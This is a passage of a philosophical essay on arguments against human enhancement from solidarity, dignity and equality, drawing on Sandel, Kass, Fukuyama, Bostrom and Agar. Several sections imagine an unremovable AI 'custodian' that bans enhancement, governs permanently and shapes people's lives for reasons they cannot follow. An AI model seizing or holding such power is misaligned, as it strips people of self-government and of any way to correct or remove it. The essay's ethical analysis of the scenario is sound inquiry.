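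This exposes a gap in the argument, because an obligation to share doesn't follow from luck alone. You did nothing to deserve two healthy kidneys, but that doesn't give a stranger a claim to one of them. Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, made a similar objection to Rawls in the 1970s. Sandel also needs the premise that our talents, or at least the rewards they bring, are partly common property. His 2004 essay says only that talents are not wholly our own doing. The 2007 book adds "nor even fully ours", as quoted in Paul Lauritzen's review for Commonweal. Many of the survey's respondents seem to reject this added claim.

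Sandel is mainly concerned with successful people, and they may be harder to persuade than most. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues ran a similar experiment with MBA students, many of whom will presumably become high earners. The students accepted more inequality than the average American did, even when luck caused it.

### What the experiments leave open about enhancement

None of these experiments involved an enhanced worker. The participants were also dividing other people's money, whereas Sandel's singer has to give up her own. And dividing six dollars is very different from setting up a tax system, although Almås and colleagues found that people who left more inequality in place were also more opposed to equalising incomes in society.

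Researchers could easily test this more directly by telling some participants that the winner was naturally quick, others that he had taken a pill to become quick, and others that his parents had given him the pill as a child. If Sandel is right, participants should let the winner keep more when a pill made him quick.

The nearest existing evidence suggests that Americans might think a child whose parents bought the pill owes more to others, not less. Lu (2024), in *Silver Spoons and Scales of Justice*, had workers and their parents complete tasks, and some workers' earnings came from money their parents passed on to them. The Americans who then divided the money showed a pronounced aversion to this kind of inequality, and a genetic advantage that parents bought looks much like an inheritance. But a talent differs from inherited money because the child has to use it, and Bartling's respondents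 thought that people earn the rewards of using their talents.

Enhancement might also make luck easier to see. In *Difficult Merits*, Drucker (2025) gave some people harder tasks than others, made the difference plain, and found that a significant share of participants compensated those with the harder task. So some people do allow for unequal difficulty when they can see it. If parents paid for their child's gift for mathematics, there would be a record of where it came from, unlike with a natural gift, and the child would find it quite hard to claim that she was self-made.

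### Whose choice it would be

Parents would make most of the genetic choices Sandel worries about, and Brighouse accepts that a child whose parents chose her genes would deserve no more credit for her talents than anyone else. He worries that other people would begin to treat traits as somebody's responsibility. His example is Down syndrome. He says that in most rich countries where abortion is legal, having a child with the condition is now usually a matter of choice, even if the parents only chose to decline a test.

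Taxpayers could then ask why they should pay for something the parents might have avoided. I think this is a better argument than Sandel's, because it can work even if successful people never believe that they made themselves.

The argument requires only that people blame those who are worse off. In January 2022, for instance, the premier of Quebec announced a health tax on adults who refused a COVID-19 vaccine, though he dropped the plan three weeks later. But Brighouse gives no evidence that support for children with Down syndrome has fallen as testing has spread, and the children are still not to blame for their condition.

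The Quebec case also shows that the argument applies to medicine as much as to enhancement. The philosopher Tom Hurka made this objection in a comment on Brighouse's post. If doctors left broken bones unset, people would limp for life, and we might all have a stronger sense of fortune and more solidarity. Medicine has reduced the role of luck in our lives, and Hurka sees nothing bad in that. Sandel would presumably reply that healing honours nature, but this appeals to giftedness and doesn't make healing any less of a threat to solidarity.

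Sandel's prediction is most plausible for adults who enhance themselves. If a safe memory drug were free to everyone, one paralegal might take it and win a promotion, while her colleague declined it because she disliked the idea of altering her mind. The first could truthfully say that the second had the same chance. But if people owe each other a share of their good luck, and luck accounts for less of the gap between these two, then the first paralegal also owes less. Sandel therefore has to show that enhanced people would share less than they should, not just less than people do now.

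### Other reasons to share, and smaller gaps

People can also have duties to each other that have nothing to do with luck. A woman who earned all her money through hard work still has to rescue a drowning child, and public hospitals treat lung cancer in people who chose to smoke. If need is enough to create an obligation, much solidarity could survive in a world where everyone had chosen their talents.

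A duty based on need, however, ends when everyone has enough, while a duty based on luck continues for as long as some people have more than others through no merit of their own. Losing the sense of giftedness might therefore leave emergency aid and basic welfare intact but weaken the case for a more equal society.

Enhancement could make society more equal. Brighouse imagines us learning to raise the intelligence of people in the lower part of the range without raising anyone else's. He accepts that this might reduce solidarity somewhat, but thinks the benefit to the less advantaged would outweigh the loss. One of his readers doubted that any society would offer such a treatment to people with low IQs and forbid it to everyone else, which is a fair worry about politics. Hurka added an old example of Jonathan Glover's, in which genetic engineering makes people more compassionate. This enhancement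 would probably increase solidarity.

Solidarity can also decline without biotechnology. Brighouse found it puzzling that Sandel's book did not acknowledge this. Sandel did so later, in *The Tyranny of Merit*. According to Hofmann's *Living Good Lives within Market Economies* (2022), Sandel there blames the loss of solidarity on market thinking and its stress on individual responsibility for success. The people he describes already believe they are self-made, though nobody has altered their genes.

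### Solidarity under an AI custodian

Applying Sandel's argument to custody again requires inference. The ban on enhancement would keep true his premise that talents are unchosen. The singer's voice and her neighbour's tin ear would both still result from the genetic lottery, and nobody could tell the neighbour that he should have had his ear improved. But the ban would not make the singer feel lucky. If unenhanced people can believe today that they are self-made, they could believe it under custody too.

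They would also have much less to share. If the custodian treats every disease at its own expense, it pays the whole 300,000 in the insurance example. The premium falls to zero, and there is no longer a pool for anyone to leave after a genetic test. The neighbour has food, a home and a doctor whatever the singer does, so she has no obligation to meet his needs. She might still owe him something because she was luckier. But if the custodian provides for everyone generously, most of what she has and he lacks is applause, which she can't divide with him, though she could teach him to sing.

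Whether this is a loss depends on why solidarity matters. If it matters because it gets people fed and treated, its decline is no loss, because the custodian does this more reliably. Sandel would welcome a cure for cancer even though it would leave neighbours with fewer patients to look after. If solidarity is valuable in itself, a custodian that provides generously takes away many of the occasions for it. But by the same reasoning, people would be better off with a custodian that left them poor enough to depend on each other, which is hard to believe.

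Norway offers some evidence against the worry that people who never need one another might come to care less about one another. It has one of the world's more generous welfare states, yet Norwegian participants in the 60-country experiment left less inequality in place than those from any other country, according to Science Norway. Having the state meet their needs has evidently not made Norwegians indifferent to bad luck. But the researchers can't say whether equality shapes these attitudes or the attitudes produce equality. Norwegians also vote for their welfare state and pay for it, which people under custody would not do.

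In the experiments by Almås and colleagues, an outsider with power over two workers decided what each would get, and the workers never shared anything with each other. Custody would have much the same structure, except that the outsider could also change the workers' abilities and refuses to. The neighbour's complaint about his ear would then be against the custodian, not the singer. Such a grievance might unite people, as shared subjection to a ruler sometimes does. But this solidarity would not be the kind Sandel hoped to protect, because it would arise even if everyone had identical talents.

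The ban would also stop people from sharing their good fortune by paying for others to be enhanced. The people with the least natural talent have the most to gain from enhancement. A singer who was keenly aware of her luck might want to pay for her neighbour's daughter to have an ear for music as good as her own, but under the ban she could only offer help such as money or lessons.

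## Dignity: the argument that human excellence depends on human limits

Many bioconservatives believe that human excellence depends on human limits, so they would think it better to become musical by practising than through enhancement. People have to work for their abilities, they grow old, and they run out of time. They argue that if enhancement removed these limits, it would also remove much of what is admirable in people. Leon Kass, the best-known defender of this view, says people would lose their dignity. The word has two meanings, and his argument is mostly about one of them.

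### Two meanings of dignity

Whether a writer thinks a murderer keeps his dignity is a good test of what the writer means by the word. In *Human Dignity and Public Bioethics*, published in The New Atlantis, the theologian Gilbert Meilaender reads Thomas Aquinas as holding that a murderer loses the dignity of a rational being and becomes more beast than man. Pope John Paul II, discussing Cain's murder of Abel, seems not to have thought that anyone could lose their dignity.

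The pope meant equal dignity, the worth every person has equally, whatever their abilities. Aquinas meant dignity as a quality, a worthiness or nobility that a person, act or life can have more or less of. A guard who humiliates a prisoner violates the prisoner's equal dignity but can't reduce it, and the prisoner may show far more dignity as a quality than the guard does.

In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept, because it usually turned out to be a vaguer name for something else, such as autonomy. Jordan (2010), in *Bioethics and "Human Dignity"*, agrees that this describes much of the literature but thinks the concept is worth saving. He defines dignity as a collection of goods that people need to flourish, including moral virtue, appreciation of beauty, a sense of oneself as an individual, community, personal agency, and "receptivity", a willingness not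 to treat nature as ours to do with as we please. Jordan says that some people have a great deal of dignity and others none at all, so he clearly means dignity as a quality.

In *Defending Human Dignity*, Kass (2008) uses both meanings, calling them the "basic dignity of human being" and the "full dignity of being human". Doctors owe every patient, however ill, respect for their basic dignity. He illustrates full dignity with the First Arkansas, a regiment of former slaves who fought for the Union in the American Civil War and sang about it as they marched. His example of its loss is the professor in the film *The Blue Angel*, who gives up his career for a nightclub singer and ends up crowing like a rooster on stage. Kass thinks the two kinds depend on each other. Nobody can be brave or wise without a living body, and human life deserves special respect because it supports powers such as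 reason and moral judgement.

When Kass objects to enhancement, he is nearly always worried about full dignity. He doesn't suggest that someone who takes a memory pill loses her right to life. Francis Fukuyama's fear that enhancement would undermine equal rights is about equal dignity, and it needs a separate argument.

### Attitude, means and ends

In his 2003 essay *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, Kass asks what would still trouble us about a drug that was safe, available to everyone and freely chosen. To find out, he examines the attitude of people who want to enhance themselves, the means they use, and the ends they pursue.

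On attitude, he criticises Sandel and also argues that people who can alter human nature without knowing what is good for it are not really its masters, because their goals will come from whims or appetites, which are themselves parts of nature they haven't mastered. This is a good warning, but it applies to anyone who shapes a child, including a parent choosing a school. And if we don't know what is good for human nature, we can't conclude that it is best left alone.

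Kass's argument about means is more original. He does not object to drugs for being artificial, because people have relied on artifice since the needle and the fig leaf. He also doesn't think every shortcut is cheating. A drug that steadies a neurosurgeon's hand isn't the source of her skill, and steroids might help a very weak man become strong enough to compete through his own training.

It bothers him that drugs and implants change people in ways they can't understand as their own doing. A woman who gradually becomes braver by making herself face things that frighten her can see how her efforts changed her. Teaching, praise and blame also work through meanings that the learner can grasp. A drug acts directly on the body, and the person who takes it only feels the result.

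Kass gives the example of a change of mood. If a man cheers up because someone he loves has just arrived, his happiness is a fitting response, and he knows why he is happy. If a pill cheers him up by the same amount, he feels better without understanding why in human terms. A pharmacologist could explain the chemistry, but Kass means a different kind of understanding. Choosing to take the pill doesn't change this, just as someone who chooses to drink is responsible for getting drunk, but the alcohol is still what makes him drunk.

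Kass thinks the same may be true of achievements. Using a calculator doesn't make him someone who knows arithmetic, and he doubts that a brain chip loaded with a physics textbook would make him someone who knows physics.

The mood example is convincing because happiness is often about something. A wife who learned that her husband's delight at seeing her came entirely from a pill would have reason to be hurt. But many enhancements would not supply the delight or the knowledge directly. Kass concedes that if coffee or Ritalin keeps him alert, he may still be the one doing the learning. A girl with an enhanced memory would still have to read the physics book. A mood drug could similarly make a listless man more capable of delight when his wife comes home. *Dignity and Enhancement* (Bostrom, 2008) suggests that some drugs might help people respond to things of value that would otherwise not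 move them.

Natural gifts also do badly on Kass's test. A woman who was born cheerful can't trace her good mood to anything she did, and her genes are no more intelligible to her than a pill would be. Bostrom argues that a trait someone deliberately chose could be more authentically hers than one she was born with. His example is a person who stays calm under stress because she takes Paxil, an anti-anxiety drug. The calm counts as hers to the extent that she takes the drug consistently and the choice fits her deepest wishes and her self-image. He accepts that calm gained through years of personal growth might have extra dignity.

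Kass's argument about means is therefore strongest against technologies that directly produce a fully formed feeling or skill. It also applies to medicine, since an antidepressant works just as directly on a sick person as on a healthy one. This may not trouble Kass, who thinks the distinction between therapy and enhancement has limited use in ethics.

That leaves the ends of enhancement, which he sums up as happy souls and ageless bodies. He thinks that shame, guilt and grief can be crippling when extreme but are otherwise fitting. Someone who saw a murder ought to remember it as horrible. No music lover would accept a pill that gave her the pleasure of listening to Mozart without the music. Many supporters of enhancement could agree with all of this, since they want drugs that help people live well, not a substitute for living. Far fewer would agree with his views on ageing.

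### Why Kass thinks mortality is a blessing

Kass makes his fullest case for mortality in *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, a First Things essay adapted from a lecture he gave in Jerusalem in 2000. He argues that each of us benefits because even a full human life has a built-in limit. He does not say that any particular death is good, and he sees no virtue in the death of a child or a young adult.

Kass argues that mortality keeps us interested in life. He asks whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games, and whether a Don Juan would be happier for having seduced 1,250 women instead of 1,000. He also argues that having limited time makes us serious, whereas Homer's immortal gods lead rather frivolous lives. He is more tentative about beauty and love, but he wonders whether flowers would move us if they never withered, and how deeply one deathless being could love another.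 Finally, he thinks that nobility requires something to lose, because an immortal can't give his life for a cause as a soldier can.

Kass also argues that children need their parents to make way for them. However healthy we are, he says, most of us eventually stop seeing the world with fresh eyes, and hope and boldness return with the young. In the 2003 essay, he asks what would become of fathers and sons if no son ever overtook his father in strength, and why the old would retire if they never slowed down. He also thinks ageing helps us accept death, and quotes Montaigne, who noticed that he clung to life less when he was ill and thought nobody could bear to become decrepit all at once.

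The philosopher Bernard Williams reached a related conclusion in a 1973 essay on Karel Čapek's play about Elina Makropulos, who has taken an elixir of life. She is 342 years old and has been 42 for three centuries. Everything bores her, and she refuses another dose and dies. Williams distinguished between desires that assume we will be alive, such as wanting not to have toothache, and "categorical" desires that give us a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see our children grow up. If Elina's character stays the same, she will eventually run out of categorical desires that suit it. If it changes enough to give her new ones, it is unclear why she should care now about the life that would satisfy them.

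In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argued that the things we value make sense only in a life with limits. Our idea of a life includes danger, loss, and stages such as childhood and old age. We have to decide what matters most because time spent on one thing can't be spent on another. Scheffler also thought we depend on other people living after us. He imagined someone learning that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after her own peaceful death. She would lose nothing herself, but much of what she was doing, such as searching for a cure for cancer, might seem pointless.

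### A longer life is not an endless one

Williams and Scheffler were writing about immortality, which no treatment for ageing could provide. Suppose a drug kept people's risk of dying at one in a thousand each year, roughly the risk for Americans in their twenties. They would live for another 1,000 years on average, and half would die within about 690. They could still drown, refuse the next dose as Elina did, or die for one another. An ageless firefighter who ran into a burning building would be risking centuries of life, so if anything she would be braver than a firefighter today.

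Williams thought death was normally a misfortune for someone who still had categorical desires, so his argument doesn't imply that 80 or 100 is the right age to die either. It supports letting people stop when they have had enough, and Elina could do that. The philosopher John Martin Fischer also doubted that boredom was inevitable. Some pleasures are used up once we have had them, but we can keep returning to others, such as music, good food or prayer, if we leave enough time in between.

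Kass argues that people who want only a little more life have no principled place to stop, because if ten extra healthy years would be welcome, so would another ten after that. He concludes that most people who ask for a few more years really want never to die. That may be true, but even if our appetite for life has no natural limit, it doesn't follow that a life of 120 or 150 years would be shallow.

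Kass also admits that a strong desire to understand the world needs no deadline, and that the best friendships seem able to grow indefinitely. He thinks these exceptions are rare, but they are a large concession from someone who ranks wisdom so highly. Bioethics Today's *Living Forever as Leon Kass* complains that he never explains why being human for longer should threaten our being human. He does give a reason, which is that deathless beings would no longer be like us in the way that matters most. That is arguable of immortals, but it is hard to see why it should be true of someone who lives to 150.

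The science writer Ronald Bailey appeals to history in *The Case for Enhancing People*, published in The New Atlantis. He quotes Michael Sandel, himself a critic of enhancement, asking whether the virtues were on greater display when Americans lived to 48 on average instead of 78, and whether we should therefore wish for shorter lives. Bailey adds that innovation has been fastest in the societies with the longest life expectancies, which counts against the view that longevity makes people complacent.

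This evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of the rise in life expectancy came from saving children. Bailey himself reports that nearly 18% of American boys born in 1900 died before their first birthday, whereas at recent death rates it would take until age 62 for 18% of a generation to die. An American who survived childhood in 1900 could hope to pass through much the same stages of life as one today, and Kass never defended infant mortality. The last century does provide some evidence about modest gains, since many more people now reach a healthy old age and nobody has shown that they love their families less, but it provides little evidence about lives of 150 years.

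Bailey reports that women had 5.5 children on average in countries where life expectancy was below 50, compared with about 2.5 where it was between 60 and 70. This seems to support Kass's claim that a world of long lives would be hostile to children, but parents may want fewer children without loving them any less. They have less reason to have six children when they expect all of them to survive, and women in the healthier countries usually have better access to contraception.

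### Whether posthumans could have dignity

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argues that posthumans could have dignity both as moral status and as a quality. Western societies have already extended full moral status to women, men without property and people who are not white, and this did not reduce anyone else's status. They could therefore do the same for posthumans. People already differ enormously in how much dignity they have as a quality, and some posthumans might have more than any of us.

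Kass predicts something much worse, that technical mastery of human nature would inevitably lead to mediocrity, drug-induced contentment and "souls without loves and longings", as in *Brave New World*. Bostrom replies that Huxley's characters are not posthuman, because their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them, leaving their minds worse than ours. He also finds no theory or data to show that this outcome is inevitable. Even one of Kass's defenders, writing in First Things' *Dignity and Our Biotechnological Future*, does not expect a Brave New World soon, arguing that human nature will never come fully under our control.

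But Kass asks whether we would want to live in Huxley's world even as Alphas, its privileged caste, and most readers would say no. His point does not depend on stunted intelligence, because clever people could still drug themselves into contentment. Bostrom acknowledges this danger too, and warns that some people might use mood drugs to "clip the wings of their own souls", but he thinks people could choose better drugs. They disagree largely about what most people would choose, which neither can predict.

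Bostrom draws on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai to define dignity as a quality. Kolnai associated it with composure, restraint, distance from corrupting influences and a quiet self-assertion. Drugs that improved self-control or helped us tolerate minor pain would presumably increase it. Drugs that greatly increased compassion might reduce it, because a more compassionate person could find it hard to stay composed in a world with so much suffering, though Bostrom would not count this as an overall loss of virtue.

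Bostrom then imagines the extreme case, a "Plastic World" whose inhabitants have complete control over their own minds and bodies and can rearrange most of their surroundings at will. He thinks they could keep their dignity by choosing to restrain themselves, for instance by leaving a redwood forest alone because they recognised its grandeur.

Charles Rubin replies in The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008) that Kolnai is the wrong ally for Bostrom. Kolnai distrusted utopias and wrote that what matters most is being able to endure what one gets, without necessarily coming to like it. On Rubin's reading, we show dignity in how we come to terms with things we did not choose, and Plastic World would have hardly any such things. He doubts that its inhabitants would restrain themselves for long, since kings who showed mercy usually did so out of religion or prudence. Rubin also cites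 George Orwell's remark that a fully mechanised world would produce "little fat men" rather than the athletes H. G. Wells expected. He suggests that Plastic World might stage "dignity games" so that its people could watch the old virtues as entertainment.

This is a strong objection to Plastic World, though Bostrom points out that even there people could not make someone fall in love with them. It is much weaker against ordinary enhancement, because a woman who takes a drug to improve her concentration still has to put up with her boss and the weather, and she will still die. Bostrom also notes in a footnote that Kolnai explicitly exempted sustained efforts at reform and improvement from his account of what is undignified. Kolnai's view therefore gives us a reason to stop short of total control, but it leaves room for a great deal of enhancement.

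The bioethicist Fabrice Jotterand went further than Rubin and argued that technologically enhanced people would lack even equal dignity. As Sandler and Basl reconstruct his reasoning in *Transhumanism, Human Dignity, and Moral Status*, human dignity comes from the uniqueness of each person's identity and life story, while technology by its nature promotes conformity and makes things replaceable. Enhancement would therefore deprive people of their uniqueness, and so of their dignity.

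Sandler and Basl reject both premises. Even if two people had almost identical life stories, neither would lose any dignity. If technology as such destroyed uniqueness, telephones, antibiotics and radiators would threaten our dignity too. Everyone in a city could wear the same model of bionic hand and still be very different from one another. Sandler and Basl think that moral status depends either on psychological capacities, such as autonomy and empathy, or on relationships of care and cooperation, all of which enhanced people could have.

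They are right about moral status, but Jotterand's worry about uniqueness makes more sense if it concerns dignity as a quality. Bostrom accepts that if someone made millions of nearly identical copies of one person, each copy might lose some of that quality. Ordinary twins evidently don't lose any, so his concession matters only in extreme cases.

### What people would have left to do in custody

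None of these writers asked what would happen to dignity if an AI preserved our limits for us. If the AI cured diseases but treated slower ageing as an enhancement to be prevented, people would still grow old and die, and would still have to learn physics from books. If dignity depends only on finitude and unaided effort, the AI would protect it very well.

An AI custodian might even preserve mortality where persuasion would fail. *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (First Things, 2009) doubts that people could bring themselves to choose death once they no longer had to die. If mortality is a blessing that hardly anyone would choose, perhaps the only way to keep it is to deny people the choice. But the same essay says that death can hardly seem acceptable once it is no longer inevitable. An old woman under the AI's custody would know that it could keep her alive. Her death would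 result partly from someone's policy, and she might not feel, as Montaigne did, that nature had led her gently towards it. By curing arthritis and dementia, the custodian would also have removed much of the decline that Montaigne thought reconciles us to dying.

Kass's argument about means also counts against the custodian. He dislikes drugs because they change us in ways beyond our understanding, and an AI much cleverer than its subjects could change them in this way without drugs. It might decide what they learn, whom they meet and which quarrels it settles, for reasons they could not follow. Kass says people can in principle see how telephones and the internet affect them, and can walk away, but nobody could walk away from the custodian.

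His argument about generations fares even worse under custody. He wants the old to make way for the young. Sons and daughters could still take over their parents' farms and orchestras, but no generation would ever take over the government, because the custodian would never retire. Bailey reports that Diana Schaub, who served on the President's Council on Bioethics, worried about near-immortal Stalins and Hitlers if people conquered ageing. Bailey thought it better to prevent tyranny than to wait for tyrants to die. Waiting would not work under custody, because only the subjects would be mortal.

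Kass's praise of the First Arkansas, a regiment of former slaves, makes the problem clearest. He says these men rose through their own power and choice, not through "another's largesse". Lincoln had already freed them on paper, but Kass is moved by their decision to fight. He also says there is no dignity in being merely "a patient", someone to whom things happen. People in an AI's custody would receive a great deal of largesse, and would be patients in this sense whenever the AI made an important decision about their future.

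People whom an AI kept unmodified would keep their equal dignity. On either of Sandler and Basl's accounts, they would have the same moral status as people today, because they would have the same minds and could still care for one another. The AI might fail to respect that status, but it could not abolish it. Their dignity as a quality would be at risk, because the AI's custody would enforce something like receptivity at the expense of personal agency. Jordan finds it hard to imagine a realistic case in which parts of dignity conflict in this way, and custody may or may not be realistic.

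How much of this quality people could keep depends on whether they would still have serious tasks of their own. Kass fears that comfort would produce Nietzsche's "last man", who wants only to be safe and content. But he also finds dignity in cooking a meal, singing a song, bathing a child and consoling the bereaved, all of which people in custody could still do. A mother would still have to raise an honest son, and could fail. Her friends would still die, and the custodian could not take her place at their funerals, however clever it was.

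Other tasks on Kass's list would mostly disappear. He admires people who struggle to provide for their children, overcome adversity and serve their country. The custodian would provide for the children, prevent most of the adversity and leave people few ways to serve their country. Jordan compares a firefighter who saves a child through courage with one who panics, crashes his truck into the building and saves the child by accident. Both children survive, but only the first man did something admirable. If the custodian put out every fire, neither man would have a child to save. Nobody should let houses burn to give firefighters a chance to be brave, and Kass, who begins his 2003 essay with a toast to biomedical science, would surely agree. Still, a world without fires, wars, poverty or elections would lose most of its public occasions for courage.

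Science and art are harder to judge. The custodian might be able to answer any question a physicist asked. Kass says the best activities, such as learning and loving, need no reward beyond themselves, so a physicist could find it worthwhile to work out an answer the custodian already had. People have gone on playing chess with enthusiasm since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But the Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019, three years after losing to an AI, and said that even if he became number one, there was an entity nobody could defeat. Bostrom points out that people could fall in rank without losing dignity, though he allows that there may be a special dignity in being the best. Under custody, no human would be the best at anything the AI could do, and the ban on enhancement would keep anyone from catching up.

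But chess is a game, and Rubin's joke about dignity games could describe custody as well as Plastic World. Suppose a town spends thirty years building a cathedral that the custodian could have finished in a week. The masons might work beautifully and enjoy every day of it. But the former slaves move Kass partly because they served a cause larger than themselves, and that cause needed them. People in custody might find few causes that needed them, apart from bringing up children and looking after each other.

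They could still find dignity in bearing custody well. Kolnai admired people who endure what happens to them without assenting to it, and by that standard an unbending dissident under the custodian might have more dignity than anyone in a free country. Her dignity would be no more a reason to approve of custody than the courage of the First Arkansas is a reason to approve of slavery. Those soldiers also helped to end slavery, whereas the dissident could only go on refusing to assent, because nobody could remove the custodian.

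Kass admires Odysseus for refusing the nymph Calypso's offer of immortality on an island without hardship. Odysseus chose to risk the sea and go home to a wife who would grow old, and Kass praises him for choosing to suffer and struggle for his home and family. People kept unmodified in an AI's custody would have the island's comfort without its immortality, and they could not leave. Their mortality alone would not earn them the same praise.

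A custodian could make this better or worse without relaxing the ban on enhancement. One custodian might run everything. Another might only prevent wars and enforce the ban, leaving people to grow food, staff hospitals and govern their own towns. People under the second would have far more to do, and some of it would matter. They would also make mistakes that the first would have prevented, including fatal ones in the hospitals. Someone who shared Kass's idea of dignity would have reason to accept some of those mistakes.

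## Equality: the argument that enhancement would divide people into ranks

Kass worried mainly about dignity as a quality, which people already have in different amounts. Other bioconservatives worry about equal dignity, and fear that enhancement would sort people into ranks. Francis Fukuyama thinks equal rights rest on something all human beings share, so altering it would remove the basis for those rights. *Protecting the Endangered Human*, by the health-law scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), predicts that posthumans and ordinary humans would enslave or kill each other. Jürgen Habermas thinks a designed person could never be their designer's equal.

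Making enhancement free for everyone would not fully answer any of these arguments. Some people would still decline it, so the two groups that worry Annas and colleagues would remain. Enhancement would still change what Fukuyama thinks we share, and some children would still be designed by other people.

### Fukuyama's Factor X

Fukuyama (2004) wrote in *Transhumanism*, a short essay for Foreign Policy, that "the first victim of transhumanism might be equality." When Thomas Jefferson declared all men equal in 1776, he left out women and black people, and Fukuyama thinks the most serious political fights in American history have been over who counts as fully human. Advanced societies slowly came to accept that anyone who is human is entitled to political and legal equality. He says this rests on a belief that we all share a human essence that matters far more than differences in skin colour,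 beauty or even intelligence. Transhumanists want to modify that essence. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), an interview with Christianity Today, he said that splitting humanity into different genetic types might destroy the basis on which we assign rights.

Fukuyama calls the essence Factor X. A review in The Christian Century lists its parts as reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. Fukuyama thinks dignity comes from all of these together, not from any one of them. A newborn baby can't speak or make moral choices, but he thinks she has dignity too because she has the genetic endowment to become someone who can.

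Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, a reply to the Foreign Policy essay, finds three assumptions in the argument: that a unique human essence exists, that only beings who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would eliminate it. Bostrom doubts the first, since the human gene pool is always changing, but focuses on the other two. If a visitor from outer space had consciousness and moral agency like ours, we would surely not deny her moral status for lacking a human essence. If Fukuyama defined the essence more broadly, as the capacity for moral agency, the visitor would have it, but so would anyone who had taken a drug to improve her memory. Enhancement would then no longer threaten the basis of her rights.

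This is a serious problem for Fukuyama. Any quality important enough to ground rights seems likely to survive most enhancements, while one that a memory drug could destroy seems too trivial to ground them. Tobey, in *What's Really Wrong with Genetic Enhancement*, also criticises Factor X as circular and incomplete. It would be circular if Fukuyama defined Factor X as whichever human qualities give us dignity, because that wouldn't explain why we have dignity.

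Fukuyama's argument is stronger if it is about what people believe. Equal rights survive in practice because most people accept them, and people might stop doing so if some of their neighbours were obviously and enormously superior. Bostrom counters that Western societies have already extended full moral status to groups that once lacked it.

They did so largely by appealing to the shared humanity that Fukuyama wants to protect. In 1787 the potter Josiah Wedgwood made a medallion for the British campaign against the slave trade, showing a chained man who asks, "Am I not a man and a brother?" The question works only on a reader who already believes that being a man is enough to make someone an equal. It would be less likely to persuade a posthuman, who might agree that the man was human but not see why that made him an equal. So the history Bostrom cites gives less assurance about posthumans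 than it seems to, though it doesn't show that they would be unjust.

### Whether greater ability could bring higher moral status

Fukuyama asks what rights enhanced people would have "when compared to those left behind". In 2009 the philosopher Allen Buchanan answered that they would have the same rights as everyone else. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, sets out Buchanan's view and attacks it.

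Moral status is how much a being's interests and rights count. Buchanan thinks people have moral status because they are persons, meaning beings who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer for themselves. He treats personhood as a threshold. A brilliant judge reasons far better than a dim burglar, but both are well past the threshold, so it is equally wrong to kill either of them. If the judge became a thousand times cleverer, she would be an enhanced person but not a higher kind of being.

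Agar answers with a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Past a strong threshold, no improvement in ability changes a being's status, while past a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish classes uses weak thresholds. Two intermediate students can differ a good deal in ability, but one who improves enough will move up. If the whole human range counts as moderate, a weak threshold explains the equality of the judge and the burglar just as well as a strong one. It also allows for "post-persons", Agar's term for beings whose moral status is higher than ours.

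If persons are already inviolable, it is unclear what higher status would consist of. Agar borrows an answer from Jeff McMahan, who thinks inviolability comes in degrees. It might be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to save a whole town from a meltdown. If so, persons are only very nearly inviolable. A post-person could be more inviolable, in that it might be wrong to sacrifice one even to save the town.

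Buchanan also objects that nobody can say what would qualify a being for this higher status. Agar replies that we shouldn't expect to be able to. Someone who truly understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the main steps of the proof. Likewise, someone who truly understood the reasoning of post-persons could do some of it, and so would be a post-person. Agar thinks we have to infer that the higher status exists from the statuses we know. Rocks have none, sheep have some, and persons have more. He argues that it would be surprising if the series stopped with us, since the ability to reason has no upper limit. He compares this with the search for intelligent life on other planets, which has to generalise from one example, while his argument can use three.

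Three moral statuses are still very few, and they aren't steps along one scale. A sheep differs from a rock because it can suffer, and a person differs from a sheep because you can reason with her. Adding more intelligence doesn't obviously produce another difference of that kind. If no human could understand the qualification for higher status, no human could check whether anyone met it, and a tyrant could exploit that. Agar says we should defer only to superior beings who are sincere, but we might find their sincerity as hard to judge as their reasons. Still, the distinction between weak and strong thresholds shows that the equality of all existing people doesn't rule out a possible being who ranks above them. *Weak transhumanism* also attributes to J. Gray the view that radical enhancement could lower a person's moral status.

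Agar thinks that post-persons are possible and that we should not create them. Agar assumes that they would treat us exactly as we deserved, without cruelty, and that this would still be bad for us. We think it permissible to run lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, though we would never do this to one person for the benefit of others. If people are protected because nobody ranks above them, post-persons might be entitled to experiment on us. We also couldn't count on sharing the benefits, since no hospital would put a monkey with Parkinson's disease ahead of a human patient. Agar isn't certain of this but thinks that, as with climate change, a moderate chance of something so bad is enough reason to prevent it. We have no duty to create post-persons, and if we don't create them, we will owe them nothing.

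Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons may be possible but argues that the comparison with monkeys is mistaken. Monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, but humans often treat them wrongly, whereas Agar stipulates that post-persons would never treat us wrongly. The right comparison is with monkeys in a world where people did only what morality allowed. If morality required people to compensate the monkeys properly, the monkeys might be no worse off than in a world without us.

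Douglas also argues that the benefits to post-persons might outweigh the harm to us. In his example, a god considers a world that has every existing animal except human beings. Creating humans would make life worse for the other animals, but it isn't clear that the god ought to refrain, because human lives can be very rich. The lives of post-persons might be richer still. This argument is less convincing than the one about compensation. A couple may not take a stranger's kidney without consent in order to have another child, however happy that child would be. Douglas adds, more convincingly, that people who became post-persons would themselves gain from the change, so some of the benefits would go to people who already exist.

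Even if Buchanan is right, equal status would not guarantee equal treatment. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a medicine and two dying patients. If treated, one can expect to live thirty more years and the other, who is enhanced, a thousand. The doctor could believe that both patients count equally and still give the dose to the enhanced patient, who would lose more years of life without it.

### Slavery, slaughter and a treaty

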